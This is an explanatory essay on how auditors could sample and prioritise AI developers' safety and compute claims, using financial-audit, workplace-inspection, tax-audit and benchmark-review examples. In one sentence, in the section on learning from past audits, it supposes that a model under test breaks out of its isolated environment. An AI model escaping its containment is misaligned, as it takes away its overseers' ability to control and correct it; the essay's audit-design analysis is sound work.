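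The upper bound on misstatement can be far higher than the errors an auditor finds. In one AICPA example, an auditor using a sampling interval of $5,000 finds six errors that add up to $1,426. The projected misstatement is $13,000 and the upper bound is $35,253. Larger samples leave more room between the upper bound and the tolerable misstatement. In another AICPA example, a bank's auditor makes 289 selections from $5 million of loans and finds two small errors. At a 10 per cent risk, the upper bound is $43,735, below the tolerable misstatement of $55,000.

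An auditor whose bound is too high can enlarge the sample. A simple way to do this, described by the AICPA, is to halve the interval and keep the same random start. The selection points for the 20 reports then become 30, 80, 130, 180 and so on. The original seven reports stay in the sample, and medium reports 2 and 4 and small reports 3 and 11 join them. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in these four, the bound falls from 370 to 170. The shorter interval accounts for 150 of that fall, because it cuts the basic 300 to 3.00 × 50, or 150. The other 50 comes from medium report 3, which is now as long as the interval, so its error adds only the actual 20 points instead of 70.

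The 5 per cent risk applies only when the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Continuing to sample until the bound looks acceptable raises that risk. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) develops confidence sequences, which are bounds that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. These could suit AI claims well, because a single check may take weeks and an auditor would want to stop as soon as the evidence allows.

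The auditor can instead plan for some errors. Suppose the auditor expects a misstatement of 40. The AICPA method multiplies this by 1.6 and subtracts the result from the tolerable misstatement, leaving 236. Dividing by 3 gives an interval of about 79, which means 13 selections. With the same 40 per cent error in medium report 3, the upper bound would have been about 285, and the auditor could have accepted the result.

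Lakis and Masiulevičius argue that an auditor who expects too little misstatement will draw too small a sample and fail to collect enough evidence. GAO says the expected misstatement affects the sample's efficiency but not its effectiveness. GAO is right as long as the auditor calculates the upper bound, because unexpected errors push it above the limit and force the auditor to do more work. If the auditor reported only the projected misstatement of 40, without the bound, a developer or regulator would get a much too favourable picture of the 20 reports.

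### The same seven checks with other methods

The auditor could also have chosen seven of the 20 reports at random, giving each a 0.35 chance of selection. Or the auditor could have used stratified selection, dividing the reports into groups and drawing from each separately. For example, the auditor might take all three large reports, two medium ones and two small ones. The table gives the chance of selecting at least one false report under each method. The figures for sampling by weight apply when the auditor lists the reports by size and shuffles them within each size.

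| False reports | Total weight | By weight | Equal chance | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large | 200 | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Two large | 400 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| One medium | 50 | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Four small | 50 | 45% | 85% | 58% |

An auditor who gave all 20 reports an equal chance of selection would have to check 16 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of two false large reports. Sampling by weight always catches both with seven checks. However, it checks the small reports less thoroughly, and HighBond's software guide *Monetary unit sampling* warns that many small problems may together be material.

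Equal-chance selection also produces erratic estimates when sizes differ this much. The PCAOB gives an example in which an auditor checks every twentieth item, finds overstatements of $3,000 and multiplies by 20 to project a total of $60,000. For the 20 reports, the multiplier is 20/7. If one large report is false, the auditor will either miss it and project nothing, or find it and project 571 points, when the true figure is 200. Sampling by weight would project exactly 200. Equal-chance selection gives the closer projection for a false small report, which has a weight of 12.5. If found, it projects to about 36 under equal chances and 100 under sampling by weight.

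Stratified selection is similar to sampling by weight, which the AICPA describes as an automatic form of stratification. For AI claims, stratified selection has the advantage that the auditor needs to decide only which group a report belongs to. Two auditors who disagree about whether a report should weigh 180 or 220 would probably both call it large. The auditor can also fix the number of small reports in advance instead of leaving it to the random start. The European Commission requires at least three items from each group sampled this way. For the 20 reports, that would mean checking three large, three medium and three small ones, or nine in all.

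According to GAO, sampling by weight requires the smallest sample of any statistical method when the weights are sound and errors are rare.

### Where AI claims break the assumptions

GAO recommends monetary unit sampling when the auditor knows the amount of each item, is looking mainly for overstatement, expects little misstatement in total, and can be sure that no item is wrong by more than its recorded amount. AI claims meet the first condition once someone has assigned each claim a weight. They often fail the second because developers may have reason to underreport compute. Sampling from reported claims is poor at finding understatements and cannot find omissions.

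It is hard to say whether they meet the third condition. GAO's auditors use the method if they expect errors in no more than 10 per cent of the sampling units, and switch to a different statistical approach if they expect errors in more than 30 per cent. HighBond's guide suggests a limit of about 5 per cent of items. An auditor new to AI claims has no earlier audits to predict the error rate from. The European Commission allows fund auditors to predict it from a small pilot sample, which would be a sensible first step here too.

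#### Small populations

Twenty reports are very few for a statistical method. Suppose the auditor finds no errors in the original seven, so that the upper bound is 300. All three large reports are confirmed, so any false claims must be in the other 17, which have a combined weight of 400. Even though the sample was clean, three quarters of the weight in the medium and small reports could still be false.

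The bound of 300 is also higher than it needs to be. The auditor made four selections from these 17 reports. If three quarters of their weight were false, the chance of four clean selections would be about 0.25^4, or 0.4 per cent, far below the 5 per cent the auditor was prepared to accept. Solving (1 − q)^4 = 0.05 gives a false share, q, of 53 per cent and an upper bound of 211, which is a better figure to report but still more than half of the weight in question.

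The European Commission's standard statistical methods need a sample of at least 30 items, so they cannot be used on the 20 reports. For populations of fewer than 300 items, the Commission allows auditors to draw a simpler random sample of at least 10 per cent of the items. They project the errors from the sample to the population but do not calculate an upper bound. GAO suggests testing everything when a population consists of a few large items. Checking all eight large and medium reports and sampling only the small ones would be broadly consistent with both approaches.

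The auditor can enlarge the population by sampling single claims instead of whole reports. If 20 reports contain 40 claims each, there are 800 claims to choose from. But this creates new problems, because a single claim is usually either true or false, and claims from one developer often share the same errors.

#### Claims that are right or wrong

Invoices are often only partly wrong, and a small tainting adds little to the upper bound, but a false claim usually has a tainting of 100 per cent. With an interval of 100, one false claim raises the bound from 300 to 475 and a second raises it to 630. These increases are the same for any claim whose weight is less than the interval. The AICPA gives an extreme example in which two accounts of $10 and $20 turn out to be worthless, and the upper bound is $31,500 with an interval of $5,000.

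This is statistically sound. A claim with a weight of 2 has only a 2 per cent chance of selection, so finding a false one suggests that there are others. But the auditor would have to persuade a developer that a wrong score on a minor test implies 100 points of misstatement. GAO notes that the bodies it audits generally resist correcting their accounts for projected errors, because no actual transactions underlie those errors. AI developers would probably object even more strongly, since the projection concerns claims that nobody has checked, many of which belong to other companies.

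Auditors could give partial scores to some claims. Understating compute by 10 per cent is less serious than understating it by 50 per cent, unless the smaller error hides that the true figure is above a threshold. It is harder to see how auditors could give a partial score to the claim that a model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons.

#### Weights that are judgements

An invoice cannot be overstated by more than its recorded value, which meets GAO's fourth condition. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) explains that election auditors can likewise calculate the largest possible error in a precinct from an upper limit on the number of votes there. The weight of a safety claim does not set such a limit. Suppose the auditor lowered the weight of the biology claim because the developer had filters in place, and the filters turn out not to work. The false claim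 then matters more than its weight suggested, and the true misstatement may exceed the upper bound even without bad luck in the sample.

One remedy is to weight each claim by its worst case, as election audits do. The auditor would give no credit for any safeguard that the audit has not tested. This raises the weights of claims about dangerous capabilities, so the auditor selects them more often. The auditor must still judge how severe the harm would be. An upper bound of 300 means little to a reader who rejects the severity scale, so the auditor should also publish the bound under at least one other scale.

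#### Errors shared by several claims

If a developer scores all its safety tests with one faulty program, every claim that rests on those scores may be false. The detection formula still works if the auditor draws claims individually at random from all developers, because it depends only on the share of total weight that false claims carry. The formula fails if the auditor chooses a few developers and checks several claims at each to reduce travel and negotiation.

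Suppose there are many developers of equal weight, and one in ten has a program that makes all its claims false. An auditor who draws 30 claims separately has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. An auditor who picks five developers and checks six claims at each also makes 30 checks, but has only a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^5), because the six claims from a developer are either all true or all false. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* tells auditors to increase their samples by 20 per cent when they select in two stages like this. That would add six checks, and using them on a sixth developer would raise the chance only to 47 per cent. The adjustment may work for public spending, but it is far too small for errors as closely linked as these.

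Shared errors also complicate projection. If the auditor finds the faulty program at one developer, projecting the error to other developers could be unfair, since they may use different software. Under the European Commission's method, fund auditors identify the full extent of a systemic error and add it to the total separately, without projecting it. In the example of the 20 reports, suppose the errors in medium report 3 came from a program that no other developer used. The auditor would then add the actual 20 points to the basic 300, for an upper bound of 320 instead of 370.

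Companies have an interest in describing every error as a special case. GAO therefore requires three things before an auditor treats an error as unrepresentative: highly persuasive evidence, a test for the same type of error elsewhere, and the audit director's approval. The auditor would also have to find out who else uses the faulty program. If several developers rely on the same public testing software, the auditor should recheck all the claims that depend on it, including those in reports outside the sample.

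## Selecting claims by the risk of error

Sampling by weight ignores how likely each claim is to be wrong. Suppose two developers state that their models refuse 98 per cent of harmful requests. One has used the same scoring program for three years, and outsiders have examined it. The other wrote a new scoring program last month. The two claims have the same weight because the same harm would follow if either were false. But an auditor with time to check only one should choose the second developer's claim.

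In risk-based selection, the auditor chooses claims by judging how likely each one is to be wrong, and sometimes also how serious the error would be. Either way, the auditor picks claims because they look doubtful, so the share of errors among them should not be used as an estimate of the error rate among all the claims.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors split the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion into three parts:

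audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves a claim that is materially wrong. It is the product of three other risks. Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be wrong if nobody at the company checked it, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it too. An auditor can only estimate inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more work. The PCAOB calculation that allowed a sampling risk of 33 per cent is a version of this formula.

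Suppose, for illustration, that a biology claim has an inherent risk of 40 per cent and a control risk of 50 per cent. The chance that the claim is still wrong when it reaches the auditor is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. An auditor who will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent must keep detection risk to 0.05 / 0.2, or 25 per cent, so the check must catch at least three in four errors of this kind. If a compute figure has an inherent risk of 10 per cent and the same control risk, its chance of error is already 5 per cent, and by the formula the auditor need not check it.

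Auditors can accept less audit risk for more important claims, so that they don't skip a compute figure that decides which laws apply to a model. At an audit risk of 1 per cent, detection risk for that figure could be no higher than 20 per cent, which requires a fairly thorough check.

The 5 per cent is the chance, before the check, that the claim is false and the auditor misses the error. The chance that a claim is false after it has passed is higher. If the auditor never rejects a true claim, it is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 per cent, for the biology claim. A claim that looked likely to be wrong at the outset deserves some suspicion even after it passes. If the biology claim had started with a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, and the auditor had reduced audit risk to the same 5 per cent, the chance that it was false after passing would be 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11 per cent.

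### Signs an auditor can observe

Auditors of AI developers cannot yet calculate such percentages, but they can look for signs that one of the three risks is high. The signs in the table are illustrative.

| Factor | Sign | Why it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The developer used a new test method | Few people have had a chance to find its faults |
| Inherent risk | The result is close to a threshold | The developer has a motive to land on one side of it |
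| Control risk | The developer has had to correct similar claims | Its earlier reviews let errors through |
| Control risk | The team that ran the test also reviewed it | People overlook their own mistakes |
| Detection risk | The developer kept only summaries of the results | The auditor cannot trace the claim to its evidence |
| Detection risk | Nobody on the audit team knows the subject | The auditor may repeat a flawed test without noticing |

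A compute figure close to a threshold is more likely to be wrong, because a developer with several defensible ways to estimate its compute has a reason to pick the one that gives the lowest figure. This risk is separate from the extra weight that closeness already gives some compute figures, so the auditor can count closeness in both the weight and the risk.

Past corrections are harder to interpret. A developer that corrected three figures last year may have poor controls, or it may be the only one that rechecks its work. It helps to know who found the errors and how quickly. If outsiders found them, the company's reviewers had missed them. If the company found them within days, its controls may be better than those of a rival that has never corrected anything.

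An auditor cannot judge internal review from policy documents alone. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on file in 2017 but did not patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. They suggest checking the change history of the training code for unauthorised or undocumented edits, and board minutes for models released despite unresolved safety concerns. An auditor at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, would probably see little of this material and so would have to assume that control risk is high.

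### Risk-based planning inside a developer

Gomez and colleagues focus mainly on internal audit, a function within a company that checks its controls and reports to its board. They describe a risk-based method in which auditors concentrate on the areas with the highest residual risk instead of auditing every department in turn. Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for the company's controls.

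The auditors start by studying the company's aims and listing its main risks, which they score by likelihood and impact. In the paper's sample list, theft of a model by a foreign state scores 15, as does a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model. A dangerous-capability test that fails to reveal a real danger scores 10, and misuse by the company's own staff scores 8. The auditors then trace how each risk could lead to harm and note the controls along the way, each of which is a candidate for an audit. For the cyberattack, the controls include the test of the model's hacking ability, the filters on its output, the monitoring of its users, the plan for responding to incidents and the decision to release the model.

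Finally, the head of internal audit draws up a plan for the board to approve. The sample plan allots 100 days to the hacking test, 100 to the filters and 80 to incident response. The hacking test comes first partly because other assurance depends on it. An outside auditor could likewise move a claim up the list if several others depend on it.

Risk also determines how often auditors return. By professional convention, they review high-risk areas about once a year, moderate ones every 12 to 24 months and low-risk ones every 24 to 36 months. Gomez and colleagues doubt that yearly reviews are frequent enough for frontier AI, where they estimate that major model releases are roughly 110 days apart. They propose that companies update the audit plan during the year, repeat some audits every quarter or half-year after serious incidents, and keep capacity for rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks.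 They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. Auditors can therefore treat the time since the last check as another sign of risk, and give it more weight for a test result than for a statement about who sits on the safety committee.

The proposal covers a developer's controls but not how to sample the developer's published claims. Its scores are illustrative, and the paper reports no trial of the method at a developer. Combining likelihood and impact in one score also hides information. On a five-point scale, 15 could mean a very likely event with moderate consequences (5 × 3) or a less likely one with catastrophic consequences (3 × 5). An auditor of claims would do better to score the chance of error and the claim's importance separately, and combine them only at the last step.

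### Ranking claims by reviewer hour

Some checks take much longer than others, so the auditor also needs to consider time. One way is to multiply each claim's weight by its chance of error, which gives the expected weighted error, and then divide that by the hours the check would take. All figures in this table are invented.

| Claim | Weight | Chance of error | Expected weighted error | Hours | Per hour |
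|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 2% | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |
| B | 50 | 10% | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| C | 12.5 | 30% | 3.75 | 5 | 0.75 |

Claim A has the most weight and B has the highest expected weighted error, but C, the smallest claim, has the highest expected weighted error per reviewer hour. The auditor could check C and B in 25 hours and expect to find 8.75 points of error, or check A in 40 hours and expect to find 4.

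The order does not depend on exact percentages. C stays first unless its chance of error is below 10 per cent or A's is above 15 per cent. The table assumes that a check always finds an error if there is one, and less reliable checks could change the order. If a five-hour check caught only one in three errors in C, C's score would fall to 0.25, level with B.

The ranking can also leave time unused when some checks are long. An auditor with 60 hours who followed it would check C and B and have 35 hours left, too few for A. Checking A and B would fill the 60 hours and raise the expected find from 8.75 to 9 points. When the list is short, an auditor can easily compare the possible combinations directly.

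If a longer list contained 20 claims like C, the auditor would spend 100 hours on them before reaching A or B. The auditor could expect to find six false claims with a combined weight of 75, but would not yet have checked a claim with a weight of 200. As in sampling by weight, the auditor should always check the largest claims and rank only the rest.

Auditors may drift towards easy claims even without such a formula, particularly if others judge them by how often they find errors. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) describes this tendency at the US tax authority. The authority audits many low-income people who claim a tax credit, because computers make their errors easy to prove, but the sums at stake are small. Ten audits of people with incomes above $10 million might find nothing in nine cases and still bring in an extra $500,000 from the tenth. Their low success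 rate makes these audits look like a poor use of staff, though they may recover far more money than audits of low-income people.

### Workplace inspections in the United States

The gains from better targeting of inspections are easier to measure outside AI. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can visit less than 1 per cent of the roughly 8 million American workplaces they oversee. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which OSHA randomly selected some of the workplaces it visited from lists of those with high injury rates.

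Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put about 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a first list and the next 7,000 or so on a second. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly picked which ones to inspect. Johnson and colleagues could therefore compare similar workplaces that the software had and had not picked. They used 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which the software had assigned 6,977 to inspection.

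On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. The researchers then estimated what the same number of inspections would have achieved under other rules. Conversable Economist quotes their results, shown here as multiples of the number of injuries the actual programme prevented.

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|
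| Actual programme: high injury rate two years earlier, then random choice | 1 |
| Worst injury record over four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest benefit from inspection predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

Choosing workplaces by their average over four years of records achieved three quarters of the gain from the best rule. A workplace can have one bad year by chance, and the problem may be gone by the time an inspector arrives. A bad four-year average is more likely to reflect a lasting hazard. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't rank a developer by its most recent mistake alone.

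The last two rules in the table serve different purposes. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily those that an inspection would improve most, though in the OSHA study the difference between the two rules was small. An AI auditor faces a similar choice between checking a developer whose claims are probably wrong and checking one that would correct a claim or delay a release after a bad finding.

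The gains were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained their models on the lists for 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those for 2007 to 2010, so they don't come only from hindsight. But every workplace they studied had already reported a high injury rate. The averages were 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers on the first list and 7.0 on the second, against 2.3 for all private workplaces. The study therefore can't show how well the rules would find a dangerous workplace that reports few injuries, which is more like a developer making a false but reassuring claim.

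### Pollution inspections in India

In the Indian state of Gujarat, officials chose which factories to inspect using judgement rather than a formula. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether that judgement had any value in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 960 heavily polluting plants, and randomly assigned 481 of them to receive extra inspections. According to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, which has the same title, each of these plants was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year in total. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 plants got the added visits.

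Inspections of these plants more than doubled, but their compliance with the rules improved only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator decided where to inspect, it focused heavily on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Those might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one.

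Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's decisions to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of choosing where to inspect. In their simulations, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model, whereas the experiment directly showed that compliance barely rose. They also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution. Even a rough idea of where the problems are can apparently make targeting much better than random selection.

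The regulator's staff, however, had experience with the plants in their area, and a new AI auditor has far less experience to draw on. Discretion also allows favouritism, because an official can choose not to inspect someone. An auditor can limit favouritism by recording the reasons for each choice before the checks begin.

### Learning from past audits

If auditors base risk scores on errors they found in the past, they can keep missing the same kinds of errors. For example, an auditor might check 40 compute claims and 10 biology claims in the first year and find 4 false compute claims and 1 false biology claim. One in ten of the checked claims was false in each group, so these results give no reason to check more compute claims than biology claims. But if the auditor divided the next year's 50 checks in proportion to the errors found, compute would again get 40 and biology 10, and the uneven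 split would continue indefinitely.

Dividing errors found by the number of checks adjusts for how often each type of claim is checked, but not for the errors that checks miss. If 30 per cent of the biology claims are false and the auditor's checks catch only a third of them, the recorded error rate will be 10 per cent, the same as for compute. The auditor cannot detect the missed errors from the audit records alone, and would need a second team to re-examine some of the biology claims that passed, with more time or better access.

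Accidents can also show which risks a selection method missed. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) proposed examining the fatal accidents that OSHA investigated from 2010 to 2012, to see how many happened at firms that it could have inspected in 2008 and 2009 but did not. If a model under test broke out of its environment, the auditor could likewise check how it had ranked the claim that the environment was isolated. This works only for errors that lead to a visible failure, and a false claim about biological weapons might not lead to one until it was too late to prevent harm.

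Each year OSHA also put some workplaces on the target list because they had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates, so that it could check their data. An AI auditor could do the same with developers whose records look unusually clean. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and this would be a useful precaution for AI auditors too. A developer that knew auditors distrusted new test methods might keep using an old one after its own staff had found a better one.

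A stronger objection to risk scores, for now, is that AI claims have no audit history. Even the simple OSHA rule needed four years of injury records, which employers have to keep whether or not an inspector visits. Nobody keeps such records of false safety claims, so a machine-learning score for AI claims would have almost nothing to learn from. A developer could also fairly object to a ranking that no one could explain or test.

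An auditor can reply that the ranking needs only rough estimates, as the example of claims A, B and C showed, and that the officials in Gujarat did well with poor information. Sorting claims into three bands by their chance of error, with written reasons for each placement, would be more honest than giving percentages. A developer could dispute those reasons more easily than a computer's prediction.

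The auditor can also revise the estimates during the audit. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers review their claims well and make false ones 5 per cent of the time, while the other half review them badly and make false ones 35 per cent of the time. A claim from an unfamiliar developer then has a 20 per cent chance of being false. If the first claim the auditor checks is false, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that the developer reviews badly, and the chance that its next claim is false rises to 31 per cent. If the first claim is true, the chance that the next is false falls to 17 per cent. Environmental regulators reason similarly when they catch one plant breaking the rules and inspect others with the same owner. The calculation assumes that the first claim was typical of the developer. If the auditor chose it because it looked weak, an error in it is weaker evidence against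 the rest.

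## What random selection adds

Picking some claims at random has two advantages over selecting them all by risk. The auditor can use the results to estimate how common errors are among all the claims, and no developer can be certain of escaping a check.

### OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with tests that decide whether an AI model has solved it. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, and developers began quoting their scores on it when they released models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 of the problems, or 27.6 per cent. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

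The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent of these problems, or about 82. The most common was a test that rejected correct solutions, for example because it required a function name that was not in the problem description.

OpenAI reviewed these problems because a model had failed them. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so this selection favoured flawed problems, and the 59.4 per cent rate can't be assumed to hold for the whole benchmark. At least 16.4 per cent of the benchmark is flawed, because the audit found 82 flawed problems out of the full 500. The audit did not cover 362 problems, and if all of those were flawed too, the share would be 88.8 per cent.

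The true share is probably much closer to 16.4 per cent, since a problem that a model solves reliably is likely to have a workable test. But some of the 362 problems could be flawed. A model can pass an unfair test if it saw the answer in training, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. A test that accepts wrong solutions would make a problem look easy, so a review of failures would tend to miss that flaw.

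OpenAI's selection suited its own question, which was whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. A fairly small random sample of the other 362 problems would have let it estimate what share of the whole set was flawed. Suppose the engineers had also reviewed 50 of the 362 at random and found 5 flawed (both numbers are invented). That 10 per cent rate would suggest about 36 flawed problems among the 362 and 118 in the whole set, or 24 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the share for the whole set would lie between about 19 and 32 per cent, a far narrower range than 16.4 to 88.8 per cent.

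### Correcting for unequal chances

An auditor can give doubtful claims a higher chance of selection and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every claim's chance is known and above zero. The auditor counts each false claim found as one divided by its chance of selection, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A false claim that had a 10 per cent chance counts as ten, because on average nine others like it went unchecked.

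In this invented example, an auditor has 100 claims and time for 18 checks. The auditor groups the claims by how doubtful they look and picks claims at random from each group.

| Group | Claims | Checked | Chance of selection | False claims found | Each counts as | Estimated false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Others | 80 | 8 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
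| Total | 100 | 18 | | 5 | | 18 |

Five of the 18 checked claims (28 per cent) are false, but the weighted estimate for the population is 18 per cent. The method is right on average because a claim with a selection chance of p appears in a share p of all possible samples and counts as 1/p each time, so each false claim's contribution averages out to one.

Projection in sampling by weight works the same way. In the example of 20 reports, dividing medium report 3's 20 points of error by its 0.5 chance of selection also gives 40.

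A single estimate can still be far from the true number. One false claim found in the second group accounts for more than half of the estimated 18. If the auditor had found none there, the estimate would have been 8, and with two it would have been 28. The auditor can reduce this variation by raising the lowest selection chances, but that leaves fewer checks for doubtful claims.

Weighting cannot correct for claims that had no chance of selection, such as the 362 problems in OpenAI's benchmark. It also fails if the auditor chose claims by judgement and only afterwards guessed their chances of selection. An auditor who sorts claims into three bands by risk of error could set the chances in advance at, say, 60, 30 and 10 per cent, record them, and then use them to select claims at random.

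### Random and targeted tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random and targeted audits side by side, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. Targeted audits aim to recover unpaid tax and usually examine specific items on a return. The National Research Program instead drew a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, though the number had been falling, and examined them almost line by line. It grouped taxpayers by income and the credits they claimed, sampled each group separately, and weighted the results to represent the whole country.

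The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay. In 2019 it put the gap at $441 billion. It leaves the targeted audits out of its estimate of individual misreporting. Even thorough random audits miss some errors, so the IRS adjusts the results for misreporting that is hard to detect.

Random audits also improve targeted ones. The IRS uses the results of random audits to train the formula that scores returns for targeted audits, so the formula reflects ordinary returns as well as suspicious ones.

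Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and ignore known problem areas. Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and produce a sound estimate. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and used different selection methods to choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

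Their own method first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would yield. It then groups returns with similar predictions, draws more often from the groups with high predictions, picks returns at random within each group, and applies inverse-probability weighting to the results. The table compares one version of this method with others. Bias is the average error in the estimate over repeated runs, and spread is the standard deviation of the estimate across runs, both as percentages of the true figure.

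| How the method chose returns | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted yield | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predicted yield, some random; estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Random within scored groups, with weighting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

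Choosing by predicted yield raised the most money, but its lead over the two mixed methods was within the margin of error. Its estimate of the population was stable but biased. The weighted method earned more than three times as much as random selection and had almost no bias, but its estimate varied about 1.7 times as much. The researchers consider a biased estimate unacceptable for many public purposes, even if it is stable.

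This spread is discouraging for AI audits, because the weighted estimate was typically off by about a quarter even with 600 audits a year, and an auditor of AI developers might manage only 50 checks. If ten random checks find no errors, the auditor can rule out only an error rate above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty clean checks lower that limit to about 10 per cent, so pooling three years of random checks would help if the error rate stays roughly constant. The pooled sample could distinguish a field where errors are rare from one where a third of claims are false, but it could not show whether the rate had fallen from 10 to 8 per cent.

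Every method in the study, including the one that relied entirely on predictions, started with two years of random audits because its model needed data to learn from. AI auditors have no such data yet, so they have good reason to choose a larger share of claims at random in the first years than later.

### When checking deters false claims

Henderson and colleagues did not model how taxpayers change their behaviour when they expect an audit. This effect could matter more than the estimate for AI claims, because a developer may base what it reports partly on its chance of being caught.

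Suppose a developer gains G by making a false claim. The auditor checks the claim with probability s, and a check detects the error with probability d. If that happens, the developer pays a penalty F. The expected penalty is s × d × F, so a false claim does not pay if

s × d × F > G

The auditor must therefore check more than G / (d × F) of such claims, the share at which the developer breaks even. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 50 and a detection chance of 0.5, that share is 10 / (0.5 × 50), or 40 per cent. The table shows how it changes with other invented numbers.

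| Gain | Penalty | Chance that a check detects the error | Share of claims to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.1 | Impossible, since it exceeds 100% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 8% |

An auditor with 40 claims and time to check 5 can cover 12.5 per cent of them, well short of the 40 per cent required in the first row. At that rate, with a detection chance of 0.5, the penalty would have to exceed 160, or 16 times the gain. If a developer that is caught also loses what it gained, the share required in the first row falls from 40 to 33 per cent.

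Deterrence depends on the product of s, the chance that a claim is checked, and d, the chance that a check detects a false claim. An auditor can therefore improve deterrence by checking more claims or by checking each one better. If spending twice as long on a check more than doubles the chance of detection, the auditor should check fewer claims more thoroughly. This may well be true of safety tests, where a quick reading of the documents can miss almost everything.

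The condition assumes that the developer lies deliberately and knows roughly what the odds are. If penalties also apply to mistakes, they can make honest developers more careful. At the break-even point in the first row, each false claim costs the developer 10 on average. An internal review that cuts the chance of a mistake from 30 to 5 per cent therefore saves the developer 2.5 on average, and is worth paying for if it costs less.

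Nobody knows precisely how much a developer gains from a false claim. Hiding that a leading model has crossed a legal threshold could be worth more than any fine. More checks may also achieve little if penalties rarely follow, and extra random inspections of factories in Gujarat barely improved compliance.

### Why developers can exploit a predictable rule

Suppose an auditor can check one of two developers each year, and the gain, penalty and detection chance are again 10, 50 and 0.5. If the auditor always checks the larger developer, that developer's expected penalty for lying is 25, which exceeds the gain of 10, but the smaller developer can lie without penalty. Alternating between them doesn't help, because each developer knows in which years it won't be checked.

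If the auditor instead tosses a coin to choose which developer to check, each has a 50 per cent chance of a check and an expected penalty of 12.5. That is more than the 10 each would gain by lying, so the auditor can deter both developers while still making only one check a year.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game, and some of the earliest versions concerned arms control. If the auditor's choice is fixed, the developer can plan around it, which gives the auditor a reason to change it. The game reaches equilibrium only when each side chooses at random with particular probabilities, which is called a mixed strategy. The developer then gains nothing by learning the auditor's exact probabilities.

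When developers are honest, checks find nothing, so an auditor short of time is tempted to skip them. Suppose a check takes 1 unit of the auditor's effort, exposing a false claim is worth 20 units, and a check has a 0.5 chance of detecting a false claim. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 10 per cent of claims are false. In the model, the two sides would settle where 10 per cent of claims are false and 40 per cent are checked. Doubling the penalty would leave the share of false claims at 10 per cent, because the auditor would then check only 20 per cent of claims.

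The auditor avoids this outcome by publicly committing to a rate slightly above 40 per cent and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing. A law or contract that sets a minimum rate would make the promise more believable. The auditor should choose which claims to check only after developers have filed them, and should make the draw in a way that outsiders can verify, so that nobody suspects favouritism.

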